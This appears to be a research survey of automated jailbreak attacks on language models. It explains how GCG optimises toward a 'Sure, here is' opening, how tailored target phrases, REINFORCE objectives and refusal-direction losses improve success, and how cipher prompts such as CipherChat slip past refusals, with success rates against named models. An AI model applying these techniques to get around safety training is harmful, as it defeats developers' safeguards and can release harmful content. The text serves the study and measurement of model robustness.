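# Cipher, persona and context-switching jailbreaks as alternative proxy goals for automated attacks on language models

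## Refusals, jailbreaks and what an automated attack searches for

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous collections of text and can write about most of what those collections contain. Developers do not want the models to provide some of this material, so they train them to decline certain requests. A reply that declines is called a refusal, and an input that gets the model to provide the content anyway is called a jailbreak. People share hand-written jailbreaks online, and researchers also build programs that search for them, often to measure how well a model's refusals withstand attacks.

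An automated attack needs a goal that it can measure after every attempt. The usual goal is for the reply to begin with an agreeing phrase such as "Sure, here is". Other possible goals are for the model to reply in a cipher, answer as a character, or treat the request as part of a story, game or other setting. All of these are stand-ins for the harmful content that the attacker wants. The reasons for using a stand-in depend on how refusals come about and how hard it is to score a harmful reply.

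### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from much of the internet. This gives the model its knowledge and most of its skills, but it also trains the model to continue toxic text as fluently as any other. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes two later stages, the first of which trains the model on example replies that people wrote. In the second, people compare several replies, and training pushes the model towards the kind they choose. These preference data favour helpful, harmless and honest replies, but they cover a far narrower range than the pretraining text.

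Refusals come from this later training. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) defines refusal training as a phase of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that guides a model towards replies people judge safe and teaches it to refuse potentially harmful queries. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk from late 2023 on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the examples pair a dangerous request with an apology and a refusal, and the model learns from a few such pairs to refuse harmful requests in general. The speaker cautions that fine-tuning only covers up what the model knows about the dangerous subject, and that the right input can still get at it.

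At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Refusal training makes "I'm sorry" likely when the input resembles the harmful requests in the training data. The attacker looks for an input that makes the same request but is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature up to August 2026 and sorted 116 attacks and 63 defences. They report that recent models resist plainly worded harmful requests better than the models used in the first jailbreak studies, but that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks. They argue for measuring resistance to plain requests and robustness to jailbreaks separately.

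### Jailbreaks and the attacker's access

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the definition that most later work builds on. An attacker starts from a prompt P that asks for something the model is trained to avoid, and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the reply is on topic for the original P. This condition excludes replies that don't refuse but still give the attacker nothing, such as a bath bomb recipe in answer to a question about bombs.

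Suppose, as a harmless example, that a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation) contains the secret word "marigold" and an order never to reveal it. A user who asks for the word gets a refusal. A jailbreak here is any message that gets the model to reveal the word. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) includes a real task of this kind. In that study, 48 participants from a master's course in Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and one of the nine tasks was to extract a hidden word that the system prompt protected. In the marigold example an instruction imposes the ban, whereas a refusal to help with a crime comes mainly from training, but in both cases only learned behaviour keeps the model from revealing information it has.

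What an attacker can try depends on access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a certain reply, would change with small changes to the input.
- Black-box with scores: the attacker sends prompts and sees the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, but nothing inside it.
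- Black-box with text only: the attacker sees the finished reply.

The last is the ordinary situation of someone using a commercial chatbot. Wei and colleagues assume it in their experiments, and also assume that the attacker can't change the system prompt or edit earlier messages. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights has white-box access and, as Peláez-González and colleagues point out, can also write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue from there.

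However, attacks found on open models can also work on closed ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describes using gradients to find attack strings and then pasting them into ChatGPT, where they sometimes worked. The speaker had hypotheses for why, and favoured overlapping pretraining data, but had no established explanation.

### An attack as a search

An attacker using a static template sends a fixed wording without revising it. An adaptive attacker revises the prompt based on the target's replies. When a program does the revising, the attack is a search with four parts.

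The first is a space of prompts. In principle this is every string the model accepts, but attackers narrow it, for instance to fluent English paragraphs, or to the original request plus a short suffix of arbitrary tokens. Even these narrower spaces are too large to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible twenty-token suffixes.

An automated attack needs a way to propose new prompts. Some programs use gradients to pick promising token swaps. Others mutate and recombine earlier prompts, as a genetic algorithm would, or have a second language model, called the attacker model, rewrite failed attempts. *EasyJailbreak* (2024), a software framework for building attacks, divides this work among interchangeable components: a mutator alters prompts, a constraint discards off-topic alterations, and a selector chooses which of the remaining prompts to develop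 further. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods the least reliable for language models, because a small change of wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

The next part is the score, a numerical estimate of how promising each prompt is, and the last is a stopping rule. The attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) runs several lines of search in parallel and stops as soon as one scores above a set threshold. If none does, it returns the best prompt it has found.

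The score matters because the proposer uses it to tell a better failure from a worse one. In the secret-word case, suppose the program gives one point if "marigold" appears in the reply and zero otherwise. This check takes little compute and is almost never wrong, though it would miss a reply that spells the word backwards. But a message that almost got the model to reveal the word scores zero, the same as a message about the weather, so the program can only guess until its first success.

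### Why the real aim makes a poor score

*AdvPrefix* (2024) defines the attacker's real aim as finding the prompt that maximises the probability of the target giving any reply that a judge would count as a harmful answer to the request. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a reply is really harmful. Nobody can list all the harmful replies, because there are countless ways to write one, each with its own tiny probability, so the attacker has to let the target write out replies and check them.

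Generating and judging full replies is slow. The model produces a reply one token at a time, possibly for hundreds of tokens, and the part that shows whether the attack worked may come near the end. The judge then has to process the reply. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient-guided attack takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the target at each, to tune a single twenty-token suffix. If each of those 256,000 queries needed a full reply and a verdict from a second large model, the attack would require a prohibitive amount of computation, and the verdicts still would not be perfectly reliable.

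Even an attacker with unlimited money would run into a mathematical obstacle. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the target gives reply y to prompt x, and h(y) for the harmfulness of that reply on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected harmfulness of the prompt is then

H(x) = Σ p(y | x) · h(y),

summed over all possible replies. A white-box attacker would like the gradient of this quantity, to know which way to change the prompt. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) shows that the gradient of log H(x) equals the average gradient of log p(y | x), where the average runs over replies drawn in proportion to p(y | x) · h(y). In words: find replies that are both likely and harmful, and change the prompt so as to make them likelier.

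But at the start of an attack almost all of the target's replies are benign, and a benign reply contributes almost nothing because its h(y) is near zero. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 replies will contain no harmful ones about nine times in ten, and the attacker will then learn nothing about how to improve the attack.

Black-box attackers face a similar problem. An attacker model can use a judge's scores instead of gradients, but this works poorly when the scores don't rise gradually. *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (2024) examined TAP, an attack that refines prompts along a branching tree, and found that scores on its ten-point scale jumped from 1 (completely harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak).

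An automated attack can therefore pursue a proxy goal, which is a measurable property of the reply that stands in for harmful content. A good proxy goal is quick to check, can be met by degrees, and tends to be met when the real goal is. For the secret-word model, a program could measure how much of the reply decodes into readable English under an agreed cipher, how consistently the reply keeps to a pirate's voice, or whether it reads as the next scene of a story. However, a reply can meet any of these goals without revealing the secret. For example, the model could write flawless cipher text about gardening, refuse in a pirate's voice, or write a scene about a guard who keeps the secret.

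Research on the usual proxy has found this gap in practice. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) compared attempts by how probable they made a chosen target reply. Attempts that left the reply improbable generally failed, but among those that made it probable, the probability did not cleanly separate successes from failures. *ECHO* (2026) replaced the agreeing-phrase goal with a direct score for the harmfulness of the reply and got far better results in the same running time. The case for proxies rests partly on the computation they save, and that saving is shrinking.

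### Counting successes

A judge has to decide whether an attack worked, whatever guided the search. Wei and colleagues read all the replies themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, without grading the answers for accuracy. Most later studies use a model as the judge, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that the choice of evaluator can change the conclusion.

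The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of requests that the judge counts as successful. These two shares can differ a lot. On a set of 32 harmful requests, the best single attack that Wei and colleagues tried got on-topic answers from GPT-4 for 94% of requests, with one try at each. When they counted a request as broken if any of 28 attacks had worked on it, the figure was 100%. Giarrusso and colleagues recorded 185 successes in 1,364 conversations, or 14%, but they counted conversations, many of which pursued the same task. These figures therefore don't show that Minerva-7B is safer than GPT-4. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published claims about safer systems or stronger attacks rest on equally weak comparisons.

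### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a cipher or a pirate voice can help get a forbidden answer from a language model. Most of the field has adopted their terms.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can make these goals conflict, so that refusing means breaking an instruction that looks harmless. For example, a user might tell the secret-word model to answer every question with the name of one flower and nothing else, which leaves no room for a sentence of refusal.

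The authors tested a serious version, a list of rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals. GPT-4 then gave on-topic answers to 25% of the 32 requests, compared with 3% when the requests were sent alone. When the rules were reversed to invite apologies, the figure was zero. The effect therefore depended on the content of the instructions, not just the presence of a long, odd preamble. The authors don't expect larger models or more data to fix the problem, because the conflict lies in what training optimises.

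Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have a skill that works on inputs where its refusals do not. The paper's main example is Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had evidently learned it in pretraining, and it gave on-topic answers to 34% of the requests when they were in Base64 and asked for a reply in the same form. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%. Its lower rate was not a sign of better safety training, since 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not read the encoding. The more capable model thus had a vulnerability that its predecessor lacked, and the authors conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea by combining techniques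 that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that safety training did not cover the combination.

Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness. In these cases, safety training covered the kind of request but with too few examples, so a small disturbance such as a meaningless suffix is enough to make the model comply.

Ciphers are easy to classify, and Wei et al., Peláez-González et al. and Giarrusso et al. all place them under mismatched generalisation. Personas usually fall under competing objectives. Wei et al. place the widely shared "DAN" prompt there, in which dense instructions for playing a character conflict with the refusal, and Peláez-González et al. classify automated persona attacks the same way.

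One of the 2023 results doesn't fit that label well. Every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4, and the paper cites evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. If extra training on role play can close the gap, part of the gap came from a lack of coverage in training. The fix was also too broad, because Claude refused even a harmless control request inside the role play. The developers keep their training data private, so the paper could test its two explanations only by observing the models' behavior.

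Researchers classify context-switching jailbreaks in different ways. Peláez-González and colleagues place nested stories under competing objectives, because the storytelling task gives the model a second goal. Wei and colleagues place a similar technique, asking for an article in the style of a particular website, under mismatched generalisation, because the site appears in the pretraining data but not in safety training. Giarrusso and colleagues use neither category. They group fiction with personas in a separate family, reasoning that both give the model a role or setting in which its usual constraints loosen.

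## The usual proxy goal: making the reply begin "Sure, here is"

People who wrote jailbreaks by hand came up with the idea of making a model agree at the start of its reply, by telling it to begin with "Sure". *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a quantity that a program can minimise. Its attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a suffix of about twenty tokens, usually gibberish, to the user's unchanged request to make a reply beginning "Sure, here is" likely. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a model that has written "Sure, here is" will probably go on to provide what was requested.

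Zou and colleagues chose a target phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. For the secret-word model of the previous section, the phrase would be "Sure, here is the secret word". They argue that a complete harmful answer would be too specific a target, because another answer may be more likely and a suffix tuned to one answer is of little use for other requests. The single word "Sure" would not be specific enough, because a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word likely.

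### The loss and the search

Write x for the whole prompt, suffix included, and t₁, …, t_H for the tokens of the target phrase. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's reply starts with that phrase:

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to begin its reply with this phrase. Each term of the loss takes the earlier words of the phrase as given, whether or not the model would have written them. The speaker in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* points out that the loss can therefore be calculated without generating a reply. The program feeds in the prompt and the phrase together and gets all the probabilities in one pass.

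The suffix is harder to handle because tokens are discrete, so a program can't adjust one slightly. At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss at every suffix position and uses it to estimate roughly how each possible swap of one token would change the loss. It shortlists the 256 most promising swaps at each position, draws 512 of these at random, computes the true loss for each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost identically but chose a single position to change in advance at each step. When the task was to make the small open model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of 100 strings and AutoPrompt on 25%.

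*TAO-Attack* (2026) shows that GCG's shortlist ranking conflates whether a swap moves the input in the direction that lowers the loss with how far it moves the input. A token far from the current one can therefore rank highly even when its direction is poor. *TAO-Attack* ranks by direction first.

With a separate suffix for each request, GCG got Vicuna-7B to attempt 99 of 100 harmful requests, and Meta's more heavily safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to attempt 56. A single suffix tuned on 25 requests at once worked on 98% of new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2. Suffixes found on open models also worked on some commercial ones. At least one of several suffixes worked for 87% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. Asking GPT-4 in plain words to start with "Sure, here's" worked for 13%.

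A graph in the same paper shows that in the first half of a search, the loss on the open models fell and success on the commercial models rose. After that, the loss kept falling slowly, but success on the commercial models declined. Zou and colleagues read this as possible overfitting to the open models.

### The weight of the first token

Suppose the target phrase has four tokens, "Sure", a comma, "here" and "is", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is

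6.91 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.11 ≈ 7.34 (the terms are rounded).

Almost all of the loss comes from "Sure". Once that word is in place, a comma and "here is" are very likely to follow, as they would in any text. If the search raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 and leaves the others alone, the loss drops to about 1.13. Making the last three tokens certain instead would have reduced the loss by only 0.43. Refusal training mainly affects the first choice, between a word like "Sure" and a word like "Sorry".

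In a longer phrase, however, the average loss can be low even when the first token is unlikely. If the first of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.05 and each of the rest has a probability of 0.99, the average loss per token is only about 0.16, yet the model will nearly always start with some other word. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) found this pattern in practice. For suffixes that failed despite a low loss, the loss on the first token was much higher than on later ones, and the model opened with a refusal and kept refusing.

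GCG returns only the suffix with the lowest loss. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, that suffix worked for 20%. When Liao and Sun instead tried every candidate the search had evaluated, at least one worked for 77% of the requests, and each broken request had on average more than 12,000 working suffixes. The comparison favors the second method, because the judges have a couple of hundred thousand chances per request to mistake a failure for a success. But *Don't Say No* (2024) sampled suffixes at regular intervals during a GCG run and also found that the one with the lowest loss was not the most successful.

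The choice of first word matters too. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) measured how likely Llama-3-8B was to begin its answer to one harmful request with each word. The probability was 4 in a million for "Here" and 8 in a thousand trillion for "Sure". "Here" was therefore 500 million times likelier, and a search that targets "Sure" starts with a loss about 20 units higher than one that targets "Here".

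### How the proxy fails

Even when a search gets the model to produce the phrase, the model often doesn't go on to comply. Thompson and Sklar describe attacks with a loss near zero in which Llama-2 wrote the agreeing sentence in full, added a "but", and refused. They call this reversing. It happened partly because some suffixes contained pieces of the target phrase, which made the model more likely to repeat them. Copying those words lowers the loss but does little to change whether the model then complies.

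*AdvPrefix* has the most careful count of these failures. Its researchers ran GCG with the usual phrase on 50 highly harmful requests and four models, four times each, and labelled all 800 replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. The paper's main comparison, scored by a model judge with the same strict standard, gives these shares for twenty-token suffixes:

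| Target model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete reply | Unfaithful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13% | 72% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 46% | 22% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 48% | 17% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 4% | 17% | 68% |

An incomplete reply might contain only the agreeing sentence. Unfaithful replies include sarcastic ones. For example, one model was asked how to plant a bomb on a plane, agreed, and then gave gardening advice about seeds. Success is about equally rare in all four rows, but for different reasons. Llama-2, the oldest model, mostly refuses outright. Google's Gemma-2 hardly ever refuses, but agrees and then writes something useless to the attacker.

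A better search would not have helped much. When the researchers wrote the agreeing phrase into the start of the reply themselves, which sets the loss to zero, direct refusals disappeared. But success was not much higher, because the model still wrote incomplete or unfaithful replies.

The proxy also penalises replies that would be useful to the attacker. A reply that complies but begins "To find the word, first…" scores badly because it doesn't match the target. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that on Llama-3-8B the loss stayed high even after the attack had begun to work, because the model was complying in its own words. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with suffixes tuned on many requests at once. Requests that the suffix has already broken still add to the average loss, so the search keeps optimising for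 them and neglects the ones it has not broken.

### Fitting the phrase to the model

The mildest remedy is to keep using a target phrase but choose a better one. *AdvPrefix* generates candidate phrases with models that have been trained to stop refusing, and rates each candidate by two criteria. The first is how often the target model gives a complete and faithful answer when its reply already starts with the phrase. The second is how likely the model is to produce the phrase before any search has begun. Longer phrases tend to do better on the first criterion and worse on the second, so the method adds the logarithms of the two probabilities, with a weight of 20 on the first.

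On Llama-3-8B, this raised GCG's success from 13% to 55% with a twenty-token suffix, and from 16% to 70% with forty tokens. The paper's headline result, an increase from 14% to 80%, comes from a setting in which the search generates the whole prompt and doesn't have to include the original request. With the usual phrase, that extra freedom did not help on Llama-3 and made Gemma-2 slightly harder to attack. A stronger search had only produced more empty and sarcastic agreement. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the newer models specifically against "Sure, here is". The higher success with new phrases is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

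Yang and colleagues kept this target but loosened it. Their prompt states openly how the reply should begin, and the loss counts only the first few tokens, which leaves the format of the rest unconstrained. In each of three runs, they tuned one prompt on 20 requests and tested it on 200. Average success on Llama-3-8B rose from 31.5% with the old method to 85.2% with the new one, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 28 points to 0.3. On this model, stating the opening alone gave 51% and shortening the loss alone gave no gain, so the full improvement required both. On Llama-2, the whole gain came from stating the opening.

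This conflicts with Thompson and Sklar's experience, in which prompts containing the target phrase were the most prone to reversal. Their search may have reached a low loss through the shortcut of copying and then stopped improving. In Yang and colleagues' design, the model can copy the phrase from the start, so the remaining loss comes from its tendency to refuse, which the search then has to reduce.

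### Scoring sampled replies

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) dropped the fixed target in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. Their attack maximises the average score a judge gives to replies sampled from the model, which is the expected harmfulness H(x) of the previous section. It is named after REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method for improving an average reward when a program can sample outcomes but can't differentiate the reward.

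At each step, the program collects a few replies, scores them, and compares each score with the mean of the others. If four replies score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first is 0.87 above the mean of the rest, the second is 0.2 below, and the last two are 0.33 below. Using these differences as weights, the search looks for token swaps that make the first reply more likely and the other three less likely, then samples again. The target therefore changes during the attack, following the kind of harmful reply that this model tends to write.

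Because harmful replies are rare at the start of an attack, Geisler and colleagues add a seed reply to the sample, by default the usual "Sure, here is" phrase. They also keep the most likely harmful reply found so far. In their framework, ordinary GCG is the special case in which the program always samples the agreeing phrase and always gives it the highest score.

They tested the method on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark with its own judge model. GCG's success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B, and from 63% to 87% on an early Gemma 7B model. Adding a random reply to the fixed phrase made no difference on Llama-3. The gains came when the program also kept the harmful reply the model was most likely to give and the reply it would give by always choosing its top token.

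These figures may be inflated, because the GCG version used the HarmBench judge both to guide the search and to count the successes. A search that exploited the judge's mistakes would also score well. Geisler and colleagues looked at randomly chosen examples and saw no systematic exploitation. But on *AdvPrefix*'s hand-labelled replies, the same judge counted too many as successes, especially incomplete and unfaithful ones.

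### Goals inside the model

An attacker with white-box access can also target the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token, instead of its reply. Thompson and Sklar first copied the target model and trained the copy on 2,500 examples to stop refusing. They then searched for a prompt that makes the original model behave like the copy, either by giving similar probabilities to each next token or by having similar activations at one of its middle layers. The copy only guides the search, and the finished attack is an ordinary text prompt. They kept a weak form of the usual goal for the first few tokens, and stopped rewarding any token once its probability passed 0.6, so that the search would not keep optimizing tokens that were already likely enough. Llama-2-7B complied with 96% of 520 requests, as graded by GPT-4o.

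In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) chose a simpler internal target. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Cakar and colleagues searched for suffixes that bring the component along this direction close to zero. They compared five versions of the loss, ranging from some that applied it at a single layer and token position to one that applied it at every layer and position.

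After 200 steps on Llama-2-7B, the broadest version succeeded on 1% of requests and ordinary GCG on none, according to the HarmBench judge. With the broadest version, 91% of replies contained none of the usual refusal phrases, compared with 76% for GCG. Checking for those phrases is a poor guide here, since 39% of replies passed with no attack at all.

In the same experiment, when the researchers removed the refusal direction by editing the model's activations directly, the HarmBench judge counted 62% of replies as harmful. The internal goal is therefore sensible, because removing the direction often leads to harmful content. But the suffixes did not have the same effect through text alone, at least in 200 steps.

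### The dispute over circuit breakers

In 2024, researchers began to argue over whether a new target phrase reveals a real weakness. Gray Swan had released models with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt the internal states behind harmful replies. A few days later, Thompson and Sklar pointed out in their post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that all the attacks in Gray Swan's evaluation had aimed for an agreeing phrase like "Sure, here are instructions". They changed the target to the opening of a numbered list of steps, found that the attack then worked, and called the defended model "moderately vulnerable" to other phrases.

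A commenter objected that this was only one example, since the researchers had picked the phrase by trying several on a single request and then reported success on that same request. The commenter also thought that the attack needed a person or a second model to write a plausible opening for each new request, and that a developer could easily train against such openings. Thompson, who posts as tbenthompson, replied that the phrase was only the fourth he had tried, and that this ease was the reason for the word "moderate". He doubted that the training would be easy, because there are many possible openings and he had seen no model come close to covering them.

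The two sides were partly measuring different things. A single success is informative about whether a defence can be broken, because the claim being tested is about the worst case. The commenter wanted to know how much harder the defence makes an attacker's work, which a single example can't show. They said it would be a strong result for circuit breakers if GCG needed four times as many runs per success, with targets picked by hand. They admitted they didn't know how well training would generalise, and claimed only that it was an obvious and easy patch to try.

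Geisler and colleagues later attacked a Llama-3-8B model defended with circuit breakers. The usual phrase succeeded on 2% of requests, *AdvPrefix*'s tailored phrases on 14%, and the REINFORCE objective on 23%. REINFORCE reached 50% on a subset of requests for which the researchers already had harmful replies from the undefended model to use as seeds. So the weakness wasn't limited to Thompson's one example, but changing the phrase alone still failed most of the time. These success rates don't directly show how much extra work the defence causes an attacker, which is what the commenter wanted to know. *AdvPrefix*'s results also suggest that training a model to resist one familiar phrase doesn't protect it against unfamiliar ones. The paper recommends training on its tailored phrases, but these experiments don't show whether a large and varied set would be enough.

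### A test for any proxy goal

These results suggest a way of judging a proxy before building an attack around it. Let G be the event that the reply meets the proxy goal. The chance of a harmful reply is then

P(harmful) = P(G) · P(harmful | G) + P(not G) · P(harmful | not G).

If a model rarely gives harmful content without meeting the proxy goal, the proxy's value is roughly the chance of reaching it times the chance that harmful content follows. In an invented example, the search reaches one goal 90% of the time, but harmful content follows in only 15% of those cases, so its value is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. The search reaches a second goal only 40% of the time, but harmful content follows in 70% of those cases, so its value is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, about twice as high. An attacker who looked only at the loss would choose the first goal.

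The *AdvPrefix* results can be split into how often a model meets the goal and how often harmful content follows when it does, if every reply that isn't a direct refusal counts as meeting the goal. With the usual phrase, the overall success rate is about 0.96 × 0.12 for Gemma-2 and 0.28 × 0.47 for Llama-2. These products are similar, but Gemma-2 nearly always meets the goal and rarely goes on to produce harmful content, while Llama-2 mostly fails to meet the goal. A stronger search could therefore still gain a lot on Llama-2 but almost nothing on Gemma-2. With tailored phrases, Gemma-2's figures become roughly 0.83 × 0.51, so it meets the goal a little less often, but harmful content follows about four times as often when it does.

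*AdvPrefix*'s selection rule is nearly the same test in logarithms, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The heavy weight on what follows the phrase makes sense because the search will greatly raise the chance of producing the phrase, so the initial chance matters less. *AdvPrefix* says the weight should depend on how strong the search is.

The second factor is easy to overestimate because it has to describe replies that meet the proxy goal during an attack, and a search will find the easiest way to meet that goal, as it did when it got Llama-2 to copy the phrase. *AdvPrefix* estimates this factor before the attack, using a simple hand-written prompt, and checks that the estimates correlate with success after the search. Any new proxy needs a similar check.

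A proxy must also be quick to check, and the agreeing phrase is one of the quickest. A white-box attacker gets an exact, finely graded score from a single pass, and an attacker who sees only text can check the opening words without waiting for the rest. A judge's scores are slower and coarser, and Geisler and colleagues had to score the beginnings of replies as well as whole ones to get scores that were graded finely enough to use. Their attacks still beat ordinary GCG on Llama-3 for most amounts of computing time, so the proxy that is quickest to check does not always produce the better attack.

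Researchers have nevertheless kept the old goal. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), from May, presents the exact agreeing phrase as the general objective of token-level attacks, and *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still defines GCG's loss by a predefined agreeing target. In September, Xiao and colleagues also kept this goal but improved the search. They run many short searches instead of one long one, continue the most promising, and give extra weight to the requests with the highest loss. These search changes alone raised GCG's success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resists GCG mainly by refusing outright, from 44% to 79% of 200 requests.

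Defenders use the same loss. *Snare* (2026) uses it to represent all jailbreaks, including hand-written ones, on the grounds that they all exploit inputs that make harmful replies likely. But the target in its formula is again a sentence of agreement, and a model can assign that sentence a high probability and still produce nothing harmful. Conversely, Geisler and colleagues warn that a model that resists attacks with this goal may seem much safer than it is, because the goal is so popular that developers will probably block its target replies first.

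## Getting the model to reply in a cipher

The agreeing phrase affects only the first words of a reply, whereas a cipher changes the whole reply. Jailbreak researchers use "cipher" loosely to mean any reversible rule for rewriting text. The Caesar cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "water the plants" becomes "zdwhu wkh sodqwv", and moving each letter back three places recovers the sentence. Researchers also count encodings that weren't designed for secrecy, such as ASCII, the standard numbering of characters in computing, which turns "water" into 119 97 116 101 114.

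An attacker can encode the request, the reply or both. Encoding only the request keeps the words that usually trigger a refusal out of the input, but the model can still decline in plain English. Asking in plain English for an encoded reply leaves those words in the input, but the reply would no longer naturally begin with "I'm sorry". Encoding both keeps the trigger words out of the input and also makes a plain-English refusal a less natural reply.

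Wei and colleagues got their 34% for GPT-4 with Base64 by encoding both the request and the reply. Encoding only the request gave 9%, and asking only for an encoded reply gave 6%. They conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply. But they tested only 32 requests, so the difference is three answers versus two, and the order was reversed on Claude v1.3, with none versus one. Encoding both had a much clearer effect, with 11 answers from GPT-4 and 12 from Claude. Wei and colleagues take the extra effect of an encoded reply as evidence that the opening of a reply influences whether the model refuses. This fits the GCG results, in which most of the difficulty lay in the first token.

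An attacker can also encode just part of the request. In *The TIP of the Iceberg*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) replaced a word that might have triggered a refusal with a small puzzle and left the rest in plain English. The model has to solve the puzzle to understand the question.

### What a program can check

A cipher is an attractive proxy goal because a program can score the reply by applying the inverse rule and counting how many of the resulting words are in a dictionary. This takes almost no time, requires only the text of the reply, and gives partial credit to a model that encodes four words out of five correctly. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a study of how models reason, used shift ciphers partly because their answers are easy to verify. Each letter is a separate step, so a program can also find exactly where the model went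 wrong.

However, this only verifies the encoding. Suppose an attacker asks the secret-word model to reply with a shift of three. The reply "pduljrog" decodes to "marigold", the secret word. "L'p vruub" decodes to "I'm sorry", and "wxols" decodes to "tulip", which is the wrong word. All three get full marks for encoding. A reply that reveals the secret word in plain English gets none, although the attack has worked. A judge therefore still has to read the decoded reply, and someone has to know whether it is accurate.

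An attacker with the model's weights could reuse GCG's loss with an encoded target phrase. Under a shift of three, "Sure, here is" becomes "Vxuh, khuh lv", and the model assigns that string a probability as it would any other. None of the main cipher attacks does this. They tell the model which cipher to use, and any search they run is for a better cipher. In practice, attackers have set the cipher as a starting condition and used a judge to provide the score.

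### CipherChat

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested ciphers systematically in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, using a framework called CipherChat. Their results and those of the later attacks described below are now historical, because the models tested date from 2023 to 2025. Franco (2026) reports in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that static templates that included ciphers succeeded in 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts on two 2026 models.

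CipherChat gives the model the role of a cipher expert, explains how the cipher works, and shows three encoded examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions, all before the encoded request. The examples teach the cipher and set a precedent for complying. A simple program then decodes the reply.

The researchers took requests from a Chinese safety benchmark, 199 in each of 11 domains such as crime, insults and privacy, and translated them into English. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to judge whether each decoded reply was unsafe, and its judgments matched those of human raters 96.3% of the time in the crime domain.

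They measured separately whether the models could hold a conversation in the cipher at all. Human raters read 50 replies per cipher and called a reply valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. The unsafe share has a different denominator, since it counts unsafe replies among all replies to the 199 requests, valid or not. For the English crimes set, the results were:

| Cipher | GPT-3.5 valid | GPT-3.5 unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
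|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| None, with harmful examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0% | not measured | 24% | not measured |
| Morse code | 0% | not measured | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar, shift of three | 0% | not measured | 94% | 73.4% |
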